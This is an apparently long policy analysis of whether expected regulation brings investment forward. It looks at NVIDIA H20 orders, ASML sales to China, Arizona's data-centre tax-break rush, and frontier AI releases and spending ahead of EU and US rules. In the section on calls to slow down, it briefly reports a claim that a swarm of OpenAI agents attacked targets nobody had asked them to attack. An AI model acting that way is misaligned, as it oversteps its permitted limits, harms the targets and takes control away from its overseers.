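### Who paid for the failed orders

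NVIDIA seems to have lost more on the unfilled orders than its customers did. It took a charge of $4.5 billion, of which $1.9 billion was for H20 stock and $2.6 billion for supplies it had already agreed to buy. According to NVIDIA, these commitments were tied to orders it had received before 9 April. The orders therefore led NVIDIA to spend money even though most of the chips never reached the buyers.

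The buyers apparently had little money tied up in their orders. On 27 April, NVIDIA held only $287 million in advance payments from all its customers worldwide, so any deposits on the unfilled Chinese orders must have been small, unless NVIDIA had returned them in the 18 days since the licence requirement. If so, a buyer could cheaply secure a place in the queue with a large order in case the restriction came late.

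This also means the $16 billion may overstate how many chips the companies wanted. A buyer that expects to receive only part of its order has a reason to ask for more than it needs, especially if it can cancel without paying much.

### Fear of a ban or demand after DeepSeek?

The companies also had reason to buy chips because demand for computing power surged in China after the Chinese lab DeepSeek became famous in early 2025. In February, Tencent began adding DeepSeek's model to WeChat, its widely used messaging app. The H20 was well suited to running such models, so orders would probably have risen even if nobody had expected a restriction.

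But demand for DeepSeek's models can't explain why the three companies were already preparing in 2024. An executive at a leading Chinese technology company told Nikkei Asia that the industry had widely expected the restriction and that every major company had stockpiled H20s. The request for a year's supply by May also fits stockpiling better than ordinary growth, although a company badly short of computing power might have asked for the same.

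DeepSeek probably increased the number of chips the companies wanted, and the expected rule probably made them want the chips sooner. Nobody has published the data needed to separate the two effects. Monthly order data would help, because the DeepSeek boom can't explain any increase before January 2025.

Some evidence suggests that the companies bought chips early for data centres they meant to build anyway. A supplier's executive who met ByteDance and Alibaba after the restriction said they were calm and that their aggressive plans to build data centres that year hadn't changed. This is one person's account, though, and neither company had much reason to tell a supplier that it was in trouble.

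The spike-and-slump test doesn't help here because the government had blocked H20 sales to China, so the fall in sales doesn't show how many chips the buyers would still have wanted. Fortune (2025) reports that NVIDIA recorded no H20 sales to China in the quarter that ended in July, the month the US began granting licences.

Expecting a restriction also changed where companies looked for chips. Chinese companies explored buying NVIDIA chips for use abroad, setting up foreign subsidiaries and working with telecom operators. Alibaba already had data centres in 13 countries outside mainland China and Hong Kong, and ByteDance had some in Southeast Asia and Europe. Chinese data centre companies also sped up their testing of domestic chips such as Huawei's. An expected restriction may therefore shift some investment to another country or supplier rather than to an earlier date.

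Large companies had an advantage in this rush. If the two reports measure the same orders, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent placed about three quarters of the $16 billion. A start-up could hardly have used a data centre in Norway that it didn't own. But without figures for the three companies' usual share of H20 purchases, it is unclear whether the rush increased concentration across firms. Small companies may have needed the H20 less. Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that Chinese chips or rented computing power could partly replace it for small and medium-sized models.

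### The October 2023 rule that started early

Chinese buyers already knew that an announced start date could change. In mid-October 2023, the US tightened its chip rules to cover the H800 and several other NVIDIA products, effective 17 November. *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel* (Lim, 2023) summarises a Wall Street Journal report that NVIDIA had finished its 2023 deliveries to China and was trying to deliver some 2024 orders before the deadline. Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and others had ordered more than $5 billion worth of chips for 2024.

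On 24 October, NVIDIA disclosed that the government had made the restrictions effective immediately, which cut the period before they applied from about a month to roughly a week.

This is a clearer attempt at retiming than the H20 rush, because customers had already placed the orders and NVIDIA was only trying to deliver them sooner. A company that plans to finish just before a deadline risks the government bringing the deadline forward, and this attempt failed for most of the chips if the report is right that NVIDIA might have to cancel more than $5 billion of orders.

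The cancelled orders did much less damage to NVIDIA than the H20 orders did later. Customers elsewhere wanted the same chips, and the company expected no meaningful effect on its results in the near term. In that case the rule changed who received the chips, while NVIDIA's total sales hardly changed. The H20 had almost no market outside China, so the money NVIDIA had spent on it was largely sunk. (It did later sell about $650 million worth of H20 chips to a customer outside China.)

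The experience of 2023 may explain why ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent started preparing in 2024, before the US had announced any restriction on the H20. If a government might act without notice, waiting for an announcement is risky. Companies then have reason to start buying at the first credible rumour, without knowing how long they will be able to continue.

### Machines for making chips

Chinese manufacturers also bought a great deal of chipmaking equipment around the time of new export controls. The best-known supplier is ASML, a Dutch company whose machines print circuits onto silicon. In March 2023 the Dutch government said it would restrict exports of some of these machines, and it began requiring licences for them on 1 September.

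China accounted for 8% of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2023, 24% in the second and 46% in the third. Total machine sales were about €5.3 billion in both the first and third quarters, so sales to China rose from roughly €0.4 billion to €2.4 billion. China's imports of chipmaking equipment from all countries grew more slowly over the full year, by about 14% to nearly $40 billion.

ASML's explanation was that it had filled less than half of its Chinese orders in earlier years and could catch up in 2023 because customers elsewhere were postponing deliveries. Most of the machines were for older types of chips, which the new controls didn't cover.

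Later sales partly support ASML's explanation. China's share of its machine sales stayed near half for the first nine months of 2024. If buyers had only been trying to beat the September deadline, sales should have dropped soon afterwards. However, buyers may have feared that the next round of controls would cover older machines too, and a series of expected rules could keep sales high for years.

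Unlike most of the H20 orders, these purchases put expensive equipment into Chinese factories. The machines can make chips for many years, although their owners may still depend on foreign companies for spare parts and repairs. The purchases are strong evidence that a lot of capital moved, but weaker evidence that expected rules were the reason.

### The Arizona tax break

In 2013, Arizona created a tax break that exempts data centres from state and local sales taxes on equipment, usually for ten years. Governor Katie Hobbs proposed abolishing it in January 2026, but Republican lawmakers resisted. Bloomberg Government's *Arizona Weighs Data Center Tax Break Pause* (2026) reports that Republican leaders announced a compromise on 9 June to pause the tax break for three years as part of the state budget.

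Hobbs signed the budget on 13 June. *This Week in State Tax (TWIST)* (2026), a newsletter from the accounting firm KPMG, explains that the state would accept no new applications for the tax break from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2029. Data centres that already qualified kept it, and developers could still apply under the old law until 30 June 2026.

The Arizona Commerce Authority received 113 applications for data centre tax breaks between 15 and 30 June 2026. It had received 123 between August 2013 and 14 June 2026, according to Axios' *Two-week surge in data center tax break applications rivals 13-year total*.

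The deadline almost certainly caused the surge. At the average pace since 2013, less than one application would have arrived in sixteen days. That average probably understates recent demand, because the AI boom came late in the period. But even if all 123 earlier applications had arrived in the previous two years, that pace would have produced only about three in sixteen days.

The window arguably opened in January, when Hobbs proposed abolishing the tax break, but most applicants waited until the freeze was law. Any earlier rush would be counted in the 123, which is too few to include a rush as large as the later one. Applications took little time to prepare, so applicants had no reason to file before they were sure the deadline was real.

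### Expansions and empty land

The Arizona Commerce Authority told KJZZ, a Phoenix radio station, that most of the 113 applications came from facilities that the programme had already approved or that were expanding. The Copper Courier's *Data center developers rush for Arizona tax breaks before three-year moratorium* similarly reports that many were for additional facilities at existing data centres.

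Russell Smoldon, a lobbyist for the Data Center Coalition, told Axios that he thought close to half of the applications were from existing facilities. The rest, he said, came largely from landowners who had no tenants or concrete plans, and he doubted that most would lead to data centres. He blamed "a little bit of panic" about the deadline. The industry benefits if the public sees the surge as harmless, but his description fits the terms of the programme.

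Arizona asked very little of applicants. Before the freeze, Arizona Legislature's *41-1519. Computer data center tax relief; definitions* required the site's address, an estimate of the planned investment and a signed statement that the company expected to meet the programme's minimum, but not a building permit, a power connection or a tenant.

The minimum is $50 million of new investment within five years in counties with more than 800,000 people, and $25 million elsewhere. The developer of a $30 billion, one-gigawatt site would meet the requirement with less than 0.2% of its budget. If an owner falls short, the state withdraws the tax break and may reclaim the tax it has waived, which would leave the owner roughly where it would have been without applying.

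Several other terms made an early application attractive:

- An owner can divide a site into several data centres and apply for each one, so 113 applications may represent far fewer sites.
- The tax break stays with a data centre when its owner sells it, and a tenant's spending counts towards the minimum. A landowner could therefore apply first and look for a developer later.
- An applicant can choose a start date up to five years away. An application from June 2026 could cover equipment bought as late as the end of 2041, or 2051 for projects that meet certain standards for green building or reuse.

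A rough calculation shows why a landowner might apply with almost no prospect of building. Arizona's state sales tax is 5.6%, before local taxes. If there is a 1% chance that somebody will one day put $1 billion of equipment on the site, the state tax break is worth about $560,000 on average, far more than it costs to fill in a form. (An executive who put the chances at 1% could not honestly sign the statement, but the programme's main penalty for an optimistic forecast is losing the tax break.)

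Applying also gave developers no reason to build sooner. Once they had secured the tax break, they had five years to meet the minimum and could use that time to learn about demand, power supplies and other new rules. They could therefore escape the rule without losing the value of waiting.

### How many will be built?

No reliable public count exists of how many of the 113 applications succeeded. Focal News' *Arizona's Data Center Tax Break Moratorium Draws 107 Applications in Two Weeks* (2026) reports 107 applications in its headline but 107 approvals in its text. The Commerce Authority had 60 days to decide on each application, so it should have decided on all the complete ones by the end of August. Under the law, an application succeeds automatically if the authority doesn't respond in time.

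The authority approved 83 of the earlier 123 applications, or about two thirds. At that rate it would have approved about 76 of the new ones. The actual number could well be higher, because existing operators know the process, or lower, if the landowners' applications were careless.

It is too early to say how many of the projects will be built. Developers have until about 2031 to make the minimum investment, and a company that has done nothing by the end of 2026 may still be on schedule. Even in 2031, a count of finished sites won't show how much investment the rush added, since many existing operators would have expanded anyway. Hobbs's spokesman, Christian Slater, told Axios that nobody would decide to build a data centre just because the freeze was coming. He is probably right, but the tax break could still affect whether a company builds in Arizona or another state.

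The surge could cost the state more than the freeze was meant to save. Hobbs said the freeze would save $57 million, and Living United for Change in Arizona, an advocacy group that wants to abolish the tax break, still expects at least that much. At the state's 5.6% rate, $57 million is the tax on only about $1 billion of equipment. A gigawatt of server capacity contains roughly $30 billion of computing hardware, on which the state tax would be about $1.7 billion. If the late applications include one site of that size, it could avoid about thirty times as much tax as Hobbs said the freeze would save. The state would lose that revenue only if the developer would have built there without the tax break.

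Developers may even have been slowing down while they prepared for stricter rules. Axios' *Arizona one of the top states for data centers* (2026) quotes Danny Seiden, head of the Arizona Chamber of Commerce, who said in April that data centre development was slowing in Arizona and other fast-growing states. He linked the slowdown to longer deliberation over data centres. He said this two months before the surge, so it doesn't describe what the applicants did next, but it suggests that a record number of applications can coexist with slower construction.

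### Do the tax breaks favour existing owners?

Existing operators probably gained the most from the rush, since they submitted many of the applications and already had land and power. Other companies can benefit by renting from them. According to DMA, a tax consultancy, Arizona officials confirmed that tenants of data centres approved before the freeze can still qualify for the tax break. DMA expects approved sites to become more valuable, although it also sells advice to companies looking for such sites.

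A tenant must use at least 500 kilowatts a month for two years or more, a small amount for an AI developer but too much for many other businesses. Owners of approved sites can probably keep part of the tax saving by charging higher rents.

An owner can charge a tenant hundreds of millions of dollars extra only by offering something the tenant can't get for less elsewhere. A developer can build in a state that still offers a tax break, or pay the tax and build in Arizona anyway. The freeze will also end in 2029 unless lawmakers extend it.

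### States and counties that gave less notice

Ohio gave developers little chance to apply early. Governor Mike DeWine "unexpectedly" paused the state's sales tax breaks for data centres in May 2026, according to Axios' *Arizona emerges as test case for AI's energy and water crunch* (2026). Illinois also suspended new tax agreements with data centre developers. In Texas, Governor Greg Abbott called for an end to some tax breaks but, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state policy, did not propose a moratorium. Developers in Texas therefore had reason to expect worse terms, but they had no deadline to meet.

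Local governments have gone further by halting the projects themselves. Casanova (2026), in *Pima County supervisors approve data center moratorium*, reports that Pima County, Arizona, which includes Tucson, voted three to two in September for a 120-day moratorium to allow time to write new zoning rules for large data centres. A moratorium like this can prevent a rush, because developers would otherwise have had those four months to submit proposals under the old rules.

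Arizona's Proposition 207 may also give landowners less reason to act early. It requires compensation when new land use rules reduce a property's value, so a landowner who expects compensation for a ban has less to gain by building before it. Arizona Daily Star's *Arizona law could be a costly hurdle for data center crackdown* (2026) describes the law as an obstacle to restricting data centres. The law may also make local governments reluctant to impose strict limits, which would further reduce landowners' incentive to hurry.

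### When does a project become safe from a new ban?

A local ban usually leads to disputes over projects that developers have already started. A developer with a vested right can finish its project under the old rules. Courts in many US states have traditionally recognised this right only if the developer holds a valid permit and has spent a substantial amount in reliance on it. Under this approach, buying land or filing an application may not be enough, so a developer that expects a ban has a reason to start construction before it takes effect.

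Some states protect developers much earlier. Texas law generally requires local authorities to judge a project by the rules that applied when the developer filed its first permit application. In North Carolina, if the rules change while an application is pending, the developer can generally choose which version applies. Developers can file without ordering chips, and these laws encourage them to file early, much as Arizona's tax programme did.

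Data centre disputes in Chatham County, North Carolina, and Hill County, Texas, have involved vested rights. Both states protect applicants strongly, but a developer's claim may still be disputed if the developer filed a vague plan, left out a required document or later changed the project so much that it no longer matches the application. Texas counties have much less power over land use than cities do, so a developer there may challenge the county's authority to impose a ban.

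Oldham County, Kentucky, at first exempted pending applications from its data centre moratorium, but then removed the exemption. A developer that had only filed an application lost its fees and planning costs, while one that had also bought land or ordered turbines could have lost much more. An exemption that a county can withdraw gives developers a reason to apply, but not a good reason to spend heavily before getting a permit.

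### How much of this was real investment?

An order or application is strong evidence of investment only if the company would lose a lot by abandoning it. The four main cases look very different by that standard.

| Case | What companies tried to do early | What moved in time | How clearly the expected rule caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA chips, October 2023 | Deliver orders meant for 2024 | Probably little, because the rule started early | Clearly |
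| H20 chips, 2025 | Get a year's supply by May | $4.6 billion of chips, including normal purchases | Partly, because DeepSeek also raised demand |
| ASML machines, 2023 | Buy machines before and after new controls | About €2.4 billion in one quarter, including normal purchases | Unclear |
| Arizona tax breaks, 2026 | Apply before the freeze | 113 applications | Very clearly |

The evidence that companies were reacting to the rule is strongest where they moved the least capital. The timing of the Arizona applications has almost no other explanation, but the applicants mainly secured an option to build later. ASML's customers took delivery of machines worth billions of euros, but they may have wanted most of them anyway.

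The H20 purchases come closest to showing that an expected restriction brought investment forward. Companies expected the restriction, said they were stockpiling and received $4.6 billion worth of chips before it began. The extra investment was probably well below that amount, since some of those chips would have arrived in the same months without any threat of a ban. The $16 billion in orders mostly shows how much buyers wanted before the restriction, which was more than NVIDIA could deliver in time.

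## Spending and model releases ahead of frontier AI laws

A developer can release a model a few weeks early far more easily than it can finish a data centre early, so if expected rules on frontier models cause a rush, it should appear first in release dates. The European Union's AI Act allows a fairly direct check, because it treats models released before a fixed date differently from later ones.

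### The EU cut-off

The AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began on 2 August 2025. Models placed on the EU market before that day have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Developers therefore had at least a year after the Act became law to release a model in the EU and qualify for the two extra years.

The strictest duties apply to models that the Act classes as a systemic risk. Developers of these models must run and document adversarial tests, assess and reduce risks at EU level, protect the model and its hardware, and report serious incidents promptly, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*. But officials could not enforce these rules until 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). A developer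 that missed the cut-off by a week therefore risked no fine for almost a year.

Many frontier models are on sale for less than two years, so a two-year exemption can cover their whole commercial life. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and withdrew it from its developer platform in July. But the short life of models also makes the exemption less valuable, because the developer soon needs a successor that has to comply. By then it must have written the procedures and hired the testers anyway, so an early release saves only the cost of putting one more model through the process.

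It is also not always clear what counts as a new model. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a developer's later work on a model as part of its life cycle. A developer might therefore have qualified with a base model and kept improving it after the cut-off.

### Releases around 2 August 2025

| Model | Developer | Release in 2025 | Days from the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 22 May | 72 before |
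| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | 24 before |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Google | 1 August | 1 before |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 August | 3 after |
| gpt-oss | OpenAI | 5 August | 3 after |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August | 5 after |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 29 September | 58 after |

Two of these releases came in the 30 days before the cut-off and three in the 30 days after. Google released Deep Think one day before the cut-off, but it was a version of Gemini 2.5, which was already on the market.

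Five releases are too few to detect a modest rush. If each was equally likely to come before or after the cut-off, four or more would come before it 19% of the time. If a rush raised the share of early releases from 50% to 70%, a researcher would need roughly 37 independent releases to have a good chance of detecting it, and releases aren't independent because developers respond to each other.

GPT-5's release is stronger evidence than the count. OpenAI could have qualified for the exemption by releasing the model six days earlier, and a developer can usually move a release by that much. Either OpenAI valued the exemption less than six more days of preparation, or something unusual delayed the model. The first explanation seems more likely, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced in July that they would sign the EU's code of practice, which sets out how to meet the duties, so they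 were already planning to comply.

Meta refused to sign the code, so it had more reason to want an exempt model. But it released no new frontier language model between April and the cut-off, perhaps because it had nothing ready.

These dates are evidence against the idea that the leading developers would rearrange their schedules to escape the AI Act. They don't rule out slower shifts, such as releasing a model in June 2025 instead of October. Only the developers' internal schedules could show whether such shifts happened.

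Developers can also respond to European rules by releasing a model elsewhere first. Euronews' *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (2026) reports that developers delayed or withheld 11% of advanced language model releases in Europe compared with the United States. The study attributes this to data protection rules, which were already in force, so this is a response to existing rules rather than expected ones.

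### Is the June 2026 order voluntary?

The order tells agencies to design "a voluntary framework" under which developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. Section 3(c) says that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but points out that it sets up classified tests and a review period before release. A later government could make both compulsory.

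For a time, developers had reason to expect something more burdensome. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says that a May draft allowed up to 90 days of access and that some industry officials wanted 14. Anthropic took about six weeks from first using Claude Mythos Preview internally to publishing its system card, so a 30-day review could fit within a similar schedule. A 90-day review would add about seven weeks, which is expensive if a model earns much of its money in its first few months.

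Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the order, before the agencies had to finish designing the scheme. If it was hurrying to avoid the review, it gained very little. According to CSIS, the government used export controls on 12 June to block non-US citizens from Fable and Mythos. These powers were separate from the June order, and an early release gave no protection against them. A developer that expects the government to act whenever a model looks dangerous can't avoid intervention by releasing it sooner.

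The superintelligence accord that six companies signed in September is also voluntary, and it covers board oversight as well (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies are now due to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 and have set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). These deadlines leave three months or less to prepare, and a company gains nothing by releasing a model before them, because the auditors will look at the whole company.

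### State laws and proposals in Congress

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but Congress has not. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more serious proposals that had been put forward by December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

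| Measure | Trigger event | Window | Models already released |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 order (voluntary) | Sharing a covered model with trusted partners | 60 days to design the scheme | Not mentioned |
| California SB 53 (in force) | Deploying a new or substantially changed model | September 2025 to 1 January 2026 | No report until a substantial change |
| New York RAISE Act (signed) | Much the same as SB 53 | December 2025 to 1 January 2027 | Probably the same as SB 53 |
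| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developing advanced models | No start date yet | No exemption described |
| MONITOR Act (proposed) | Releasing a model | No start date yet | No exemption described |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Using a model internally or releasing it | 18 months after passage for most duties | No exemption described |

The last column reflects what Hashim and colleagues describe for the three federal proposals. Lawmakers could still add exemptions.

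Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the other two state laws by requiring outside evaluation of models. An exemption from that requirement would be worth more than an exemption from publishing a report, but still little compared with the cost of a frontier model.

AI companies released several frontier models in what looks like a rush before California's SB 53 took effect. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law on 29 September 2025. In the roughly seven weeks before it took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 (12 November), Google released Gemini 3 Pro (18 November), Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 (24 November) and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 (11 December).

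But SB 53 is a poor explanation for the cluster. For a new model, it mainly requires developers to publish a report on risks and tests, and these companies already published similar reports. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Competition explains the timing better, since OpenAI reportedly rushed out GPT-5.2 in response to Gemini 3. There was also no lull afterwards, as OpenAI and Anthropic both released new models on 5 February 2026. A researcher who looked only at release dates before 1 January would probably have wrongly attributed the cluster to SB 53.

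Developers have even less reason to hurry before New York's law takes effect, because California already requires much the same documents.

The original FRONTIER Act shows how expectations can change within months. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that two Republicans and a Democrat were among its backers in July. The bill would have varied developers' duties by size and replaced state rules with uniform national ones. The December version leaves stronger state laws in place, and the original bill's Republican sponsor has not joined it. In July, a developer could reasonably have expected a single federal standard, but in December it has to allow for several state laws, three federal proposals and the chance that Congress passes nothing.

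### A limit on growth could reward a head start

The SAFE AI Act contains the provision most likely to cause a rush to acquire computing power. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast they increase their models' capabilities or the "inputs" used to develop those models, which could include computing power.

A head start helps under such a limit even without an exemption, as it did in the three-lab race. If a regulator let each developer increase its research computing by 50% a year, a developer starting with 100,000 chips could have 225,000 two years later. If it had bought another 20,000 chips before the rule took effect, it could have 270,000, a gain of 2.25 chips for each extra chip bought early.

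If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, most duties would start around the end of 2028, two years after lawmakers published the draft. That would give developers enough time to finish at least one large training run, and some could finish a data centre.

However, the draft has one Republican backer and may not become law. It would allow the regulator to set growth limits but not require it to. A developer could spend two years acquiring chips and then find that the regulator had limited capabilities instead, or had chosen an earlier baseline. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, so a company that alarmed officials with a sudden build-up might not have the full 18 months.

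### Spending by the cloud companies and labs

Well before any of these proposals, capital spending by the largest cloud companies rose quickly. The table uses calendar-year figures from the companies' own reports. Microsoft's and Meta's figures include finance leases, and Amazon's are net of sales and incentives, so the figures are only roughly comparable across companies.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
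|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78 billion | $128 billion |
| Microsoft | $76 billion | $118 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $53 billion | $91 billion |
| Meta | $39 billion | $72 billion |
| Total | $246 billion | $409 billion |

The total grew by 66% in 2025. For 2026, Commercial Observer's *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* cites an estimate of over $600 billion for these four companies and Oracle. That is up 36% on 2025, which implies a 2025 total of about $440 billion for the five. NVIDIA forecasts nearly $800 billion for 2026, which would be a rise of about 80%.

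If spending by the five had grown by 66% again, it would have reached about $730 billion in 2026. NVIDIA's figure is $70 billion higher. An expected rule could explain some of that difference, but it is only 9% of the total, and several other changes in 2026 could also account for it. Companies had also ordered many of this year's chips before the release of Mythos in April made the US government take model rules more seriously.

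Forecasts for 2027 also don't suggest that companies are moving spending from 2027 into 2026. If they were, one would expect the 2027 forecasts to fall, or at least to rise more slowly. In mid-2025, Goldman Sachs projected that the large cloud companies would spend $1.15 trillion from 2025 through 2027. About a year later, it projected up to $1.1 trillion for 2027 alone. This doesn't rule out a rush to spend before a rule that starts in late 2028, because spending in 2027 could be part of that rush.

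The labs' funding rounds have grown even faster, according to their own announcements.

| Round | Raised | Valuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2024 | $6.6 billion | $157 billion |
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | $3.5 billion | $61.5 billion |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion |
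| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion |

OpenAI's funding rounds grew sixfold between October 2024 and March 2025, then threefold over the following year. The sixfold increase came just after President Trump took office and revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, when developers had less reason to expect strict federal rules. Investors agreed to pay the $40 billion from the March 2025 round in stages, so some of the money arrived after the announcement.

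### Other reasons to spend early

*Demand.* Dubach reports in the blog post *Two Anthropics* that Anthropic's revenue grew about tenfold a year for three years, to an annual rate of roughly $10 billion. A company growing that fast would want far more computing power even without proposed regulation. Wang and Chen (2026) find in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* that real revenue growth and use by businesses support a good part of AI companies' valuations. They also find that capital spending has outpaced revenue in some parts of the industry, so current demand can't explain all of the spending.

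AI models have improved predictably as developers have used more computing power. Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if this continues for another year or two, AI could become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". An executive who believes this already has a very strong reason to build now, and an expected compliance cost of a few percent would hardly change the decision.

Chips are sold out and companies that order later have to wait behind earlier buyers, so they have a reason to order early regardless of regulation.

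*Cheap finance.* Economists describe an asset's price as its fundamental value, meaning the discounted value of the cash it will earn, plus any bubble on top:

P = F + B

When B is positive, a company can sell new shares for more than they are worth, so it has a reason to raise money before the bubble bursts. Funding rounds then cluster even if no one expects a new law. Wang and Chen see signs of bubbles in private labs, small application companies and speculative data centre projects, but much less in the large suppliers that already earn high profits. The size of a round therefore can't show whether a lab feared a market crash or a stricter law.

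*Tax rules.* In July 2025, Congress permanently restored the right to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the first year, for equipment bought after 19 January 2025. The previous law was phasing this out by 2027. Deducting the full cost at once, rather than over the standard five-year schedule for computers, is worth about 2.6% of the purchase price, assuming a 21% tax rate and an 8% discount rate. For the $30 billion of computing hardware in a gigawatt of capacity, that is almost $800 million, nearly as much as the $1 billion cost of the security rule in the earlier example.

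A researcher who ignored this tax change could easily mistake its effect for a response to expected regulation. But the two should affect timing differently. A permanent deduction raises investment by making equipment cheaper whenever companies buy it, so it gives them no reason to invest before a particular date.

### What companies and investors say

Executives have given other reasons for building early. In July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors that the risk of investing too little was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. In October 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta was "front-loading" its computing capacity to be ready in case superintelligence arrived sooner than expected. If it arrived later, he said, Meta could use the extra capacity in its main business or build more slowly for a while.

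Zuckerberg described changing the timing of spending in almost the same terms as the argument about expected rules, but he cited a technological deadline instead of a legal one. Either deadline would produce the same spending figures, so statements of motive are unusually important for telling the two apart.

Investors have worried more about a fall in spending. The Swiss bank UBS considered this risk in June 2026, while the government was restricting Fable 5. Its *What tighter US frontier model rules could mean for the AI trade* argues that lasting restrictions could give labs less reason to train more capable models. It estimates that about half of the demand for AI computing comes from training. On that figure, a rule that cut training by a fifth would cut total demand by about a tenth. UBS thought any effect on the sector would probably be small, and had little confidence that the restrictions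 would last. UBS doesn't suggest that anyone would buy chips sooner to beat a rule.

These statements are only moderately good evidence. A company that told investors it was hurrying to escape a safety law would embarrass itself and make the law more likely, so we would expect it to stay silent whether or not it was hurrying. In other industries, however, truck dealers, an executive at a Chinese technology company and a lobbyist for data centres in Arizona all spoke openly about buying or applying early because of a rule. If a similar rush were a major cause of AI spending, some supplier or banker would probably have mentioned it by now.

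### Calls to slow down

Some leading figures in AI have asked for new rules. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that companies may be close to automating AI research and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing progress across the whole frontier. The signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan.

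Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that developers must improve their models more slowly. He gives two reasons. AI has started to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposes three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
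2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

The heads of other large AI companies soon joined the call, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026). In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement.

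In June, Amodei called for binding tests and government power to block releases. A company rushing to act before a rule takes effect would normally want that rule to be late and weak, so his requests are evidence against a rush at Anthropic, at least in training and releases.

They say less about investment. Amodei writes that pacing doesn't mean halting training or technical progress, and in November he called a pause infeasible and undesirable. None of his three steps limits how many chips or data centres a company buys. A lab could sincerely support slower research while building as much computing capacity as it could afford, and that extra capacity would leave it better off under a growth limit like the SAFE AI Act's.

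The employees' statement also supports one premise of the argument for a rush, because it says each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Under that pressure, a developer can want a common rule and still hurry until one is in place.

A company that publicly asks for regulation may still favor a weak law. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might even make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. If he is right, Anthropic may have been trying to influence the law's content more than its timing. In his November essay, Amodei asks for more than Hashim finds in the draft, so the company's position may have changed, or the essay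 and the draft may have served different purposes.

These calls may even have encouraged other developers to rush. When the head of a leading lab says strict rules are necessary, other developers have reason to think such rules are more likely. If expected rules do speed up investment, orders from companies that oppose regulation should have risen after 12 September, when Amodei published his essay.

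### Comparing covered and uncovered firms

Several studies of other industries compared firms covered by a rule with firms that weren't. For AI, this comparison would probably miss part of the effect, because uncovered rivals would speed up their spending too. Suppose an expected rule raises spending growth at covered firms from 60% to 80%, and uncovered rivals, afraid of falling behind, increase theirs from 60% to 70%. The comparison would show an effect of 10 percentage points, even though the rule added 20 at the covered firms and 10 at their rivals.

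The number of covered firms is also very small. A CSIS survey of models identified only OpenAI and xAI as developers that SB 53 would clearly cover, though it relied on public estimates of training computation. Two companies are too few for a statistical comparison, and the largest developers differ from smaller ones in many other ways.

A comparison within each company may work better. A rule on training new models gives a developer a reason to bring training forward, but not to spend more on running existing models for customers. Researchers could check whether the share of computing power used for training rises as a rule approaches and falls afterwards. This would control for cheap finance, taxes and general demand, which affect both uses. Developers rarely publish the split, but a regulator could ask for it. Labs also move computing power from customers to training when they are close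 to finishing a model, which could be mistaken for a response to the rule.

### Looking for a slump after the start date

If developers changed the timing of their releases or training runs because of a rule, there should be fewer of them just after it starts. But leading developers released major models within five days of the EU cut-off and within five weeks of SB 53 taking effect, so no such drop is apparent in either case.

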